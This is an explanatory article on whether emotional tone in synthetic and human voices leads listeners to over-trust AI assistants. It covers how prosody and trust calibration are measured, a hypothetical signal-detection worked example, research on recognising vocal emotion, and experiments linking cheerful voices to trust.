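# Emotional tone in synthetic voices and over-trust in AI systems

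## What do emotional prosody and over-trust mean, and how are they measured?

Emotional prosody is the part of speech, apart from the words, that listeners use to infer feelings such as anger, fear, happiness or sadness. People produce it whenever they talk, and voice assistants now produce it too. Over-trust is the usual term for trusting a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether emotional prosody in voice assistants leads users to over-trust them.

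Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when the last train to the airport leaves, and it says 11.40 when the correct time is 11.10. The assistant could give the same wrong answer, in the same words, in a flat voice or in a warm, unhurried one with more variation in pitch. If the traveller would have checked the timetable after the flat answer but doesn't after the warm one, the tone has done harm. If the traveller would have checked in both cases, or in neither, the tone has made no difference to the outcome, even if the warm voice was more pleasant to listen to.

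### The terms

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words. *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* gives as examples the rising pitch at the end of a question and the harsh timbre and clipped words of a threat. Only the threat is emotional prosody, because the rising pitch serves a grammatical function. Prosody can also signal irony. If an experimenter raises the pitch of a sentence to make it sound happy, it may also sound like a question, and a listener who hesitates may be reacting to the apparent question.

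*The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of research and concludes that it is still unclear how acoustic features map onto emotional states. Researchers who want a warm and a flat version of the same sentence therefore have to play the recordings to listeners and ask what feeling they hear, because there are no agreed values of pitch and speed for either tone.

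Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of people's trust in robots, quotes a standard human-factors definition of trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what a person does with the agent's output. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes reliance as the driver keeping the automation switched on and watching the road less. Much reliance, like watching the road less, consists of not doing something, which is harder to record than an action such as following an instruction.

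Over-trust is trusting a system more than its reliability justifies. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A person can over-trust a system without over-relying on it, and vice versa. For example, a traveller who thinks an assistant is excellent may still check the timetable out of habit, while one who thinks it is poor may follow it because there is no time to check.

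Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how often it is right. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 review, treats it as the accuracy of a trust judgement, meaning how closely a person's belief about the system matches its real trustworthiness. Measuring calibration requires measuring both in comparable units. A trust rating of six on a seven-point scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 70%, but a listener who expects 85 right answers in 100 from an assistant that gives 70 over-trusts it by 15 percentage points.

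Studies often lack independent evidence of how the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states that a direct assessment of calibration needs such evidence. The study had none, so it asked users whether they thought their own trust matched the system's performance. The question is reasonable but cannot detect over-trust, because someone who trusts a system too much will normally believe that the trust is deserved.

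### How machines came to speak with feeling

A synthetic voice is machine-generated speech, and the way it is generated has changed twice in a few years. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's own voice products. The original ChatGPT Voice was a pipeline of three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user, a large language model wrote a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software read the reply aloud. Responses were slow and stilted, and information was lost between the stages. A plain transcript leaves out tone, so the language model in such a pipeline has little evidence that a user sounds frightened or amused.

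The second generation put listening and speaking into a single model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), one neural network processed text and audio from input to output and answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation. The card also contains an early warning about over-trust. OpenAI wrote that delivering the falsehoods AI models sometimes state in a human-like, high-fidelity voice may lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust".

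These models still took turns, waiting for a silence before they replied, and a short pause or a passing car could trigger an interruption. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, which engineers call full-duplex. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the older systems used a small separate model, the turn detector, to guess when the user had finished. GPT‑Live has no turn detector in its audio path. The voice model itself determines many times a second whether to speak, wait, pause or interrupt, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

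OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Dictation turns a user's speech into text, and the user may well read the answer on a screen, so the number of people who hear a synthetic voice each week is lower. OpenAI does not give that number. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees voice becoming the main way people use AI.

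GPT‑Live often speaks answers that another model has worked out. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the task to a stronger text model in the background and then speaks the result. OpenAI opened the system to outside developers in September 2026. According to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers set the agent's tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and choose the reasoning model separately. This bears directly on over-trust because a developer can make the voice warmer without making the answers more accurate.

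In OpenAI's head-to-head comparisons, people strongly preferred GPT‑Live to the previous voice mode, both overall and for how naturally the conversation flowed. These comparisons measure liking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes scores for "emotional reliance", but these rate the safety of the model's replies to difficult prompts, not how listeners behaved. The larger model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on prompts from real users, a difference that was not statistically significant, and rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on artificial prompts. The card does not test whether people follow wrong answers more often when they hear them in this voice.

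### What a test of over-trust needs

Such a test repeats the traveller's situation many times, with a flat and a warm version of each answer, and randomly assigns which version a listener hears. Everything except the tone has to stay the same. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues describe an established method from research on human speech, in which the same performer speaks similar material in several emotions, so that a difference between recordings comes from the emotion. The equivalent for a synthetic voice is one speaker identity reading one fixed script. Telling one live assistant to be warm and another to be neutral is a much weaker design, because an instruction about conversational style can also change the wording and, in a full-duplex system, may change the murmurs and the timing of interruptions. If users then follow the warm assistant more, researchers can't tell which of these changes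 was responsible.

The assistant's accuracy must also be the same in both voices, and it must be below 100%. If the assistant is always right, users cannot over-rely on it, and following it more often is always an improvement. Many studies of voice and trust include no wrong answers, or measure trust in a task where right and wrong do not apply. Their results can show that tone raises trust, but not that it raises trust too far. Both voices should give the same wrong answers, with each one spoken flatly to some listeners and warmly to others. Otherwise, the most tempting mistakes might all happen to be in the warm voice.

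Studies need to record behaviour as well as ratings, because people's ratings often don't match what they do. Agreeing with the assistant doesn't by itself show reliance, since the person may already have held the same view. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), an analysis of how people use AI recommendations, handles this in two ways. Where the data include a person's own first decision, it looks only at cases in which that decision differed from the AI's and counts how often the person switched. Where the data lack a first decision, it compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. Suppose 50% of the control group would pick a certain option unaided, and 80% of people pick it when the AI recommends it. The advice raised the share by 30 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 60%.

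Records of real conversations, however numerous, are no substitute for an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's written answer and the user's next message. Among replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% and carried on in the rest, which the study counted as acceptance. But a user who carried on may have checked elsewhere first, and the study did not test whether the answer was true. A high acceptance rate in such data therefore does not show how well users judged the answers. Biswas and Lin distinguish trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, and note that appropriate reliance depends on the accuracy of the advice.

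### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment that meets these conditions, an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Listeners hear the answers in either a neutral or an expressive voice, and accept or reject each one.

| | Neutral voice | Expressive voice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 30) | 12 | 18 |
| All answers followed (of 100) | 68 | 81 |
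| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 75 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that listeners followed, which was 12 of 30 for the neutral voice and 18 of 30 for the expressive one. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that they rejected, which was 14 of 70 for the neutral voice and 7 of 70 for the expressive one. A decision is correct when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so listeners made 74 correct decisions (56 + 18) with the neutral voice and 75 (63 + 12) with the expressive one.

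The measured effect of the expressive voice depends on which answers are counted. The voice led people to accept 13 more answers, of which 7 were right and 6 were wrong, little better than chance. This raised over-reliance on wrong answers by half and halved the rate at which people rejected right ones, but barely changed the number of correct decisions.

Signal-detection theory separates the two things that are tangled together in these figures. The theory supposes that each answer strikes the listener as more or less convincing, and that the listener accepts it when the impression passes some threshold. Right answers are on average more convincing than wrong ones, but the two kinds overlap, so any threshold lets some errors through. Let H be the share of right answers that the listener follows and F the share of wrong answers. F is then the rate of over-reliance, and 1 − H the rate of under-reliance.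 *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, and z(0.50) is zero. Sensitivity, d', is how far apart right and wrong answers seem to the listener. When d' is zero, the listener cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the listener's threshold for accepting an answer, relative to the midpoint between right and wrong answers. It is positive when the listener is cautious about accepting answers and negative when the listener accepts them readily.

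For the neutral voice H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, so

d' = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.10 and c = −(0.842 − 0.253) / 2 = −0.29.

For the expressive voice H is 0.90 and F is 0.60, so

d' = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 and c = −(1.282 + 0.253) / 2 = −0.77.

Listeners accept more answers than before, both right and wrong, but they tell the two apart about as well, so sensitivity has hardly changed. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and two proportions per voice are too few to check this. A change in c also does not show whether the listener became less careful or the answers began to sound better, because a lower threshold gives exactly the same numbers as a voice that makes every answer, true or false, a little more convincing.

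Thirty wrong answers is also a small sample. If each count came from a separate set of independent decisions, the rise from 12 to 18 would be about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two before they rule out chance. Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the assistant is wrong, so they need many questions to measure it with a highly accurate assistant.

### When more reliance is a mistake

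In the example, total reliance rose from 68 answers to 81, but that rise alone would not have been enough to show over-reliance. If listeners to the expressive voice had followed 63 right answers and still only 12 wrong ones, total reliance would have risen to 75, while over-reliance would have stayed at 40% and d' would have climbed to 1.53. A voice that sounded hesitant when the answer was doubtful might have this effect. Comparing total reliance with accuracy is not enough to detect over-reliance either. Listeners to the neutral voice followed 12 wrong answers and rejected 14 right ones, but they followed 68% of answers overall, which looks like near-perfect calibration for an assistant that was right 70% of the time.

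Whether the expressive voice in the original example did more harm than the neutral one depends on how bad each kind of error is. If rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and following a wrong one does k units, the total harm is 14 + 12k for the neutral voice and 7 + 18k for the expressive voice. The totals are equal when k is 7/6, or about 1.17. For any larger k, the neutral voice is better. At k = 5, for example, the total is 74 for the neutral voice and 97 for the expressive one.

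Signal-detection theory can also be used to work out the best threshold for accepting an answer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion maximises the expected payoff, so it depends on how common each kind of case is and how bad each kind of error is. With 30 wrong answers to every 70 right ones, the best value of c is ln(30k/70) / d', where k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. If d' is 1.10 and the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the best criterion is −0.77, which is the one listeners used with the expressive voice. With the neutral voice, they were too suspicious. If k = 5, the best criterion is +0.70, so listeners accept answers far too readily with both voices, and more so with the expressive one.

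The traveller's question about the last train is of the second kind, because believing a wrong answer would mean missing the flight, which is much worse than spending a minute checking a correct answer against the timetable.

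## How do listeners recognise emotion in a human voice?

A warm tone can change what listeners do only if they hear it as warm. Psychologists have studied how people recognise emotion in voices since at least the 1930s, mostly by playing recordings of actors and asking listeners to choose the emotion they hear from a list. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) reviewed 104 studies of emotion in speech. With five emotions to choose from, listeners typically pick the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

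The lens model describes how listeners can combine several features of the voice, none of which is reliable alone, into a judgement of emotion that is usually right. For example, people speak loudly when they are angry, but also when the room is noisy.

### From the speaker's body to the listener's judgement

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model for perception in general, and later researchers adapted it to the voice. In their version, a feeling changes the speaker's body, which changes the sound of the voice, and the listener infers the feeling from that sound.

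Fear prepares a person to run, so the heart works harder and the body takes in more oxygen. Anger tightens the muscles of the larynx and raises the air pressure below the vocal folds, which changes the timbre of the voice. Stress can make a speaker short of breath and tense the muscles used in speech, according to *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*. It is less clear that every emotion has its own bodily pattern. Juslin and Laukka argue that several do, but concede that the evidence from heart rate and similar measures is disputed.

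Speakers also shape their voices on purpose. Researchers call bodily influences on the voice push effects and social influences pull effects. When a tired receptionist has to sound cheerful for work, both affect the voice the caller hears.

Listeners recognise emotion from cues such as pitch, loudness and speed, each an uncertain sign of what the speaker feels. But the cues overlap, so one can stand in for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. *Emotional expression in music* explains that this substitution keeps communication stable despite background noise and differences between individuals. If a bad telephone line removes the high frequencies from an angry voice, the listener can still go by its loudness and speed.

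Researchers can measure each link in the chain separately. In a simplified form, the lens-model equation is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here r is the correlation between the emotion the speaker expresses and the one the listener reports. Rₑ is how well the measured cues predict the speaker's emotion, Rₛ is how well they predict the listener's judgement, and G is how closely the two sets of predictions agree. (The full equation has a second term for information that the measured cues miss.) If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.9 and G is 0.7, then r is their product, 0.50. Recognition may be low because the speaker's voice gives weak evidence of the emotion. If Rₑ is only 0.5, r falls to 0.32 even though the listener uses the cues exactly as before.

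Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, applied this approach to recordings of actors from two cultures and languages expressing fear, anger, happiness and sadness. They measured the acoustic cues by computer and also asked listeners to describe the voices, since perceived loudness can differ from the energy a microphone records. The results confirmed that arousal, meaning how worked up or calm the speaker sounds, is central to what listeners infer.

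*Behind a Voice There is a Speaker* (Pinheiro, 2025) reviews recordings of electrical brain activity that suggest listeners recognise emotion in a voice quickly, in three stages. The brain analyses the sound after about 100 milliseconds, separates emotional from neutral voices by about 200, and evaluates what the emotion means from about 300 onwards.

### What anger, fear, happiness and sadness sound like

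Modern work on the cues draws heavily on Banse and Scherer's 1996 study of 14 emotional states. They took 29 acoustic measurements from actors' recordings and looked for combinations that predicted listeners' answers. The pitch descriptions in the table below largely follow their results, as summarised by Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues. The loudness and speed columns reflect the general tendency of aroused speakers to talk louder and faster.

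| Emotion | Pitch | Loudness | Speed | Voice quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot anger | High, limited movement | Loud | Fast | Bright, tense |
| Panic fear | High, limited movement | Loud | Fast | Tense |
| Elated happiness | High, more movement | Loud | Fast | Fairly bright |
| Sadness | Low | Quiet | Slow | Thin |

A bright voice has a lot of energy at high frequencies. Anger, panic and elation share high pitch, loudness and speed, so listeners have to tell them apart by pitch movement and voice quality. Sadness is easy to distinguish from those three but harder to distinguish from boredom, which is also quiet and slow. Juslin and Laukka report that listeners commonly confuse sadness with tenderness, though they seldom confuse it with happiness.

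The table describes strong versions of each emotion, and milder ones can sound quite different. In Banse and Scherer's results, the anxious voice was quiet and in the middle of the pitch range, unlike the panicking one. Despair was high and bright and did not resemble sadness. Reviews have to group such states together to compare studies. Juslin and Laukka counted worry and terror as fear, and both quiet sorrow and crying despair as sadness. The average for one of these groups may not match any recording in it.

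Such descriptions are also relative. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues point out that a speaker's sad voice is often lower than their happy voice, but that this does not show how much lower a voice must be to sound sad. They describe an experiment that blended recordings of two emotions, such as happiness and sadness, in small steps. Changes in pitch, loudness, duration and timbre all affected which emotion listeners heard, but researchers have not yet followed this up by measuring the thresholds.

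### How often listeners are right

Recognition rates from different experiments are hard to compare, because a choice between three emotions is easier than a choice between ten. Juslin and Laukka therefore converted the results of 39 speech studies to a common scale, an index called pi. If P is the proportion of correct answers and k is the number of options, then

pi = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2))

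Pi estimates how often a listener would be right if there were only two options, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. A listener who gets 70% right with five options has a pi of 2.8/3.1, or 0.90.

The next table gives Juslin and Laukka's averages for listeners who share the speaker's culture and for those who do not. The percentages come from applying the formula in reverse for a test with five options.

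| Emotion | Same culture: pi | Five-option equivalent | Different culture: pi | Five-option equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.93 | 77% | 0.91 | 72% |
| Sadness | 0.93 | 77% | 0.91 | 72% |
| Fear | 0.88 | 65% | 0.82 | 53% |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 63% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Tenderness | 0.82 | 53% | 0.71 | 38% |
| Overall | 0.90 | 69% | 0.84 | 57% |

Pi understates the cultural difference. The overall drop from 0.90 to 0.84 equals about 12 percentage points on a five-option test. The drop is about 21 points for happiness, but only about 5 each for anger and sadness. Happiness is usually the easiest emotion to recognise in a face, so the difficulty here is specific to the voice. The cross-cultural figure for tenderness deserves little weight because it comes from a single study with three speakers.

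A newer meta-analysis by Laukka and Elfenbein (2021) covers many more emotions, including awe, relief, embarrassment and doubt. Pinheiro gives its average accuracy as 84.3% overall, 84.9% for negative emotions and 79.7% for positive ones. These averages cannot be compared with the five-option percentages above because Pinheiro's table does not give the number of options listeners had. They are consistent with the older review's finding that listeners recognise negative emotions more easily. Laukka and Elfenbein also found an in-group advantage, meaning that people recognise emotions better in speakers from their own group.

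All these rates can flatter listeners who favour one answer. Suppose an experiment plays 160 clips, 40 for each of four emotions, and a listener labels 30 of the 40 angry clips as angry. The raw hit rate is 75%. But if the listener gave the answer "angry" 50 times in all, 20 of those answers were wrong. The unbiased hit rate takes account of this by dividing the square of the number of hits by the number of angry clips times the number of "angry" answers:

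30² / (40 × 50) = 900 / 2,000 = 0.45

This is the same as multiplying the share of angry clips the listener caught (0.75) by the share of "angry" answers that were right (0.60). A listener who called every clip angry would have a raw hit rate of 100% but an unbiased hit rate of 0.25. The chance level also changes, since fifty "angry" answers given at random would produce 12.5 hits on average and an unbiased hit rate of about 0.08, so 0.45 is still far better than guessing.

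To correct recognition scores for bias, researchers need to know which wrong answers listeners gave as well as how many. Juslin and Laukka wanted to make this correction but found that very few studies published the information. Some of the high score for anger may therefore reflect listeners' readiness to answer "angry".

### Acted voices and multiple-choice answers

Critics object that such experiments test people's knowledge of theatrical conventions. Actors supplied the voices in 87% of the studies that Juslin and Laukka reviewed, and 12% used natural speech. Most of the natural recordings came from aviation accidents, where the researchers could be fairly confident that the speaker was afraid. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite evidence that acted and spontaneous recordings differ acoustically, and warn that actors may overuse stereotypes. They add that hiring people without acting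 experience may not help, because anyone asked to sound sad is acting, and untrained speakers may do so with less variety.

Many researchers first play their recordings to a small panel and discard those whose emotion the panel fails to recognise. This inflates recognition rates in the main experiment and makes each emotion appear to have a more uniform sound than it had in the original recordings.

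In reply, Juslin and Laukka point out that listeners recognised natural expressions well above chance. Their own experiment, which kept every recording, also found accuracy similar to that in the other experiments. Studies of natural speech tended to report lower accuracy, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the reviewers allowed for other differences between experiments, such as culture and the number of emotions. With so few natural samples, however, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that people recognise emotion only in acted speech, but too limited to estimate how much accuracy they lose with ordinary speech.

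Spontaneous speech is hard to study because nobody knows for certain what the speaker felt. With acted speech, researchers can treat the emotion the actor was told to express as the right answer. With a recording of a real quarrel, they have to infer the emotion from the situation or from the speaker's later report, and either may be wrong. The speaker's words may also reveal the emotion. Researchers can filter the recording until the words are unintelligible, but filtering also damages the voice quality that listeners rely on.

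Multiple-choice answers are also a problem because listeners can reach the right label by elimination. If the options are anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral, a listener who can hear only whether the speaker is worked up or calm can narrow each clip down to anger, fear and happiness or to sadness and neutral. Guessing within those groups would give a score of 40%, twice the chance rate. A listener who could also tell pleasant from unpleasant feelings would have to guess only between anger and fear, and would score 80%. Listeners could therefore reach the usual 70% without being able to tell anger from fear.

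One remedy is free labelling, in which listeners describe the emotion in their own words. They can no longer answer by elimination, but the researcher has to decide whether "irritated" counts as a correct answer for anger, and grouping words generously can restore much of the help the list gave. Juslin and Laukka's averages do not show how well people do without a list, because they include only results that could be expressed as a choice between set emotions. Some of the experiments they reviewed asked listeners to rate how strongly they heard each emotion. This method typically gives lower accuracy, but as with natural speech, the difference was not significant once the reviewers allowed for other factors.

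### How far the code varies between people

Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, used 3,252 minutes of recordings by 432 speakers from around the world to test whether a feeling alters everyone's voice in the same way. If it did, a single set of rules would work for all speakers. They studied the sound that speakers produced and did not measure how well listeners recognised the emotion.

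They reduced each recording to seven acoustic factors, among them loudness, tempo and voice quality. Their model then gives every emotion a score:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

The x values are the recording's seven factors, and the b values are weights for how strongly each factor indicates the emotion. The constant a adjusts for some emotions being more common in the data. The model converts the scores to probabilities and predicts the most likely emotion. Each weight has a global part, which is the same for everyone, and can also have adjustments for country, language, sex or individual speaker.

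The weights were fairly steady within a single collection of recordings, but often differed between collections by more than sampling error could explain. The statistical method would tend to hide such differences, because it pulls extreme estimates from small collections towards the average. Earlier reviews had led the researchers to expect faster speech in happiness and lower pitch in sadness, but their estimates supported neither. They caution that their factors do not correspond exactly to raw speed and pitch.

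A model with only global weights did much better than one that did not use the sound, so speakers across the world have something in common. Models with adjustments for country, language, sex and speaker did better still, and these adjustments contributed more to the predictions than the global weights did. Some of the apparent variation between cultures may come from differences between recording projects, since each collection usually came from one country and one language, often from speakers at a single institution.

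In a preliminary test on new speakers, this kind of model identified 22.7% of emotions correctly, averaged over seven categories, where guessing would give about 14%. A standard machine-learning method scored 25.5%. Human listeners generally do far better in experiments with a similar number of options, probably in part because they follow how the voice changes from moment to moment, while the seven factors summarise a whole recording. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite repeated findings that changes in pitch over time help to convey emotion.

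### Are there separate emotions to recognise?

Researchers disagree about what listeners are recognising. According to basic-emotion theory, anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a few other emotions are distinct reactions that evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. Each has its own inborn form of expression. Juslin and Laukka defend this view by pointing out that people recognise vocal emotion across cultures and that four-year-olds can identify emotions from a voice. They also note that birds and mammals tend to make harsh, low sounds when hostile and purer, higher ones when frightened or friendly.

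Dimensional theories describe feelings by their position on a few scales, usually arousal and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). They account well for the mistakes listeners make. The voice carries many cues to arousal but few obvious ones to valence, which would explain why happiness is hard to recognise by ear. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so a listener who perceived only those two qualities would have to guess between them and would identify each about half the time. Listeners from the speaker's own culture identify them at rates equivalent to 77% for anger and 65% for fear, so they evidently hear something more. They might perceive each emotion as a separate category, or use a third scale, such as how much in control the speaker sounds.

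Constructionists argue that no emotion has a fixed biological signature. They think people learn from their culture which bodily states and situations to call anger, for example, so expressions of emotion should vary widely between groups, individuals and occasions. The variation that van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found fits this view, but constructionists have a harder time explaining why recognition of anger and sadness falls so little when speaker and listener come from different cultures.

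Appraisal theories take a middle position, allowing for regular links between feeling and sound as well as a great deal of variation. In these theories, an emotion depends on how a person assesses an event, for example whether it is new, whether it threatens a goal and whether the person can cope with it. Each assessment affects the muscles and the voice in its own way, so two frightened people may sound different if one sees a way out and the other doesn't.

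The existing data cannot easily decide between these theories, partly because researchers' methods tend to assume one of them. Juslin and Laukka left out studies that measured only dimensions such as arousal, and van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri sorted all their recordings into six emotions and neutral. Broader studies suggest that these categories are too few. According to Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues, pitch is higher in joy and amusement than in lust and admiration, and speech is faster in joy and pride than in pleasure. Researchers who label all of these emotions "happiness" average together voices that differ in pitch and speed, which are among the cues they want to measure.

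### Who is speaking

Most of this research treats the speaker as a source of unwanted variation. Pinheiro argues that this is a mistake, because listeners form an impression of the speaker while working out the emotion, and each judgement can influence the other.

Pitch is the clearest example of a cue whose meaning depends on the speaker. Men's voices average about 120 hertz and women's about 220, so a voice at 180 hertz is seven semitones above the male average and about three and a half below the female one. That pitch could suggest excitement in a man and calm or sadness in a woman. Listeners therefore need some idea of who is speaking before they can judge whether the pitch is unusual, and they seem to get it early enough. Brain recordings show responses to a speaker's age and sex after about 120 milliseconds, before responses to emotional and neutral voices begin to differ.

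That early impression may also mislead listeners. People associate low voices with men, and men with aggression, so Pinheiro suggests that listeners may be quicker to hear anger in an ambiguous male voice than in a female one. Similarly, a curt remark might sound less hostile if the listener knows the speaker is kind. Pinheiro presents these ideas as hypotheses for future experiments, based partly on research on faces. The case for accounting for differences between speakers is stronger than the case for any particular bias. Juslin and Laukka had already found that people differ widely in how well they express emotions, and that several studies had recorded only one speaker.

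Emotion's effect on impressions of lasting traits, such as trustworthiness, is better established than the reverse. These impressions form somewhat later than the first response to emotion. Listeners who hear a stranger speak angrily may conclude that the stranger is aggressive, even though the anger may soon pass. Pinheiro suggests that people may not separate judgements of emotion and personality at all when a voice is unfamiliar.

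## Does a speaker's tone make people trust them?

People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness from less than half a second of speech. In *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage in a neutral tone. They extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 0.39 seconds, and played the clips to 320 listeners, who each rated the voices on one of ten traits. The 28 who rated trustworthiness agreed well as a group, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how reliable a group's average rating is) of 0.93 out of a possible 1.

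Individual listeners agree much less than this suggests. Alpha depends on the number of listeners, k, and the typical correlation between any two of them, r:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 28 listeners and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, the average correlation between two listeners' ratings is only about 0.32. A second group of 28 would probably rank the voices in much the same order, but two people picked at random would often disagree.

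Listeners can also agree about a speaker and still be wrong. For example, people tend to assume that a man with a low voice is tall, although pitch is a poor guide to body size. Researchers usually check impressions of personality against ratings by the speakers themselves and by people who know them. McAleer and colleagues report that earlier studies found a moderate match at best, and only for a few traits. Even a good match would be weak evidence that listeners can judge honesty, since a dishonest speaker may claim to be honest.

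According to Pinheiro, listeners begin to form impressions of trustworthiness about 350 milliseconds after a voice starts. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, cite evidence that these impressions strengthen gradually over the first 800 milliseconds. Hearing more speech does not erase them. Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018), in *Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content*, found that impressions from one word correlate with impressions from a whole sentence by the same speaker.

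### Cheerful and unhappy voices

McAleer's speakers all tried to sound neutral. In *Angry, old, male*, Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the same person changes tone. Twenty Singaporean speakers with acting experience said two bland sentences in 13 ways, including happy, proud, afraid, angry and sad. Eighty listeners rated how trustworthy the speaker sounded in each of the 520 recordings, and a separate group rated how positive and how aroused the voices sounded.

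Listeners trusted pleasant, positive voices more. When a voice was one standard deviation more positive, its odds of reaching any given trust rating were 1.91 times as high. For example, if one recording had a 50% chance of scoring at least five out of seven, a recording one standard deviation more positive would have a 66% chance. Arousal, or how energetic the voice sounded, had no consistent effect.

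The team had retracted an earlier version of the paper because its acoustic measurements wrongly included pauses and unvoiced sounds. Schirmer, Feng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Retraction* that the results for the speakers' emotions changed very little in the new analysis. But because the analysis placed all the recordings on one scale from negative to positive, it does not show how each emotion affects trust. A listener might find an angry voice and a frightened one equally unpleasant, but hear anger as a threat and fear as a warning.

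Listeners risk nothing by rating a voice, so Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, tested whether a cheerful voice also persuades people to hand over money. Eighty people each played 20 rounds of an investment game, in which a player gives money to a partner who may or may not return a share. In each round, the player received 10 units of game money, heard a short phrase such as "Get ready, it's me" and invested between 1 and 10 units. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner, which was actually a computer program, returned some of it. On average, generous partners returned 180% of the original investment and stingy ones returned 60%.

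All the players heard the same man, but half heard him sounding cheerful and half neutral. In an earlier test with other listeners, the cheerful version had scored 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral one 4.17. This clear difference in ratings did not carry over to the game:

| Average investment (units out of 10) | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| First round, before any returns | 6.15 | 5.70 |
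| All rounds, generous partner | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| All rounds, mean partner | 4.00 | 4.46 |

Players responded strongly to the partner's behavior but hardly at all to his voice. For average investments, the data were about ten times as likely if the voice made no difference as if it did. The cheerful voice's influence also did not change as the game went on.

The first round is the most interesting because players had only the voice to go on, but its result is inconclusive. The difference was 0.45 units, with a margin of error of nearly one unit either way. The experiment rules out a large effect of cheerfulness on a stranger's first decision, but a boost of one unit out of ten remains possible.

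Voices can affect investments in this kind of game. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, Torre, White and colleagues (2023) found that players placed more trust in partners who spoke relatively slowly or with a standard accent. The effect of accent persisted even after the partner's behaviour had become clear. Earlier experiments by Torre's group also found higher investments in "smiling" voices. Knight and colleagues point out that those experiments used several speakers, a range of accents and long sentences in which the partner promised to repay the money. A warm tone may make a promise more believable, but it couldn't have that effect on "Get ready, it's me", which isn't a promise.

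The cheerful voice may also not have sounded trustworthy enough to change behaviour. Researchers struggle to make short clips differ much in how trustworthy they sound. In *The sound of trustworthiness* (2017), Belin, Boehme and McAleer blended recordings of "hello" into a series running from untrustworthy to trustworthy, and exaggerated both ends. Average ratings still ranged only from 189 to 307 on a scale of 0 to 500, as Knight and colleagues note.

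Pinheiro reports that people also rate speakers as more trustworthy when the emotion in their voice sounds authentic. A volunteer asked to sound cheerful might therefore win less trust than someone who is obviously pleased to see the listener. This finding also concerns ratings, and a speaker can sound authentic without feeling the emotion.

### Why confidence is different

A traveller who asks a stranger for the time of the last train needs the stranger to be honest and to know the answer. A cheerful tone suggests goodwill, which makes a deliberate lie less likely, but friendly people are as likely as anyone else to misremember a timetable. A confident tone is some evidence that the answer is right, because people tend to sound surer of things they remember well.

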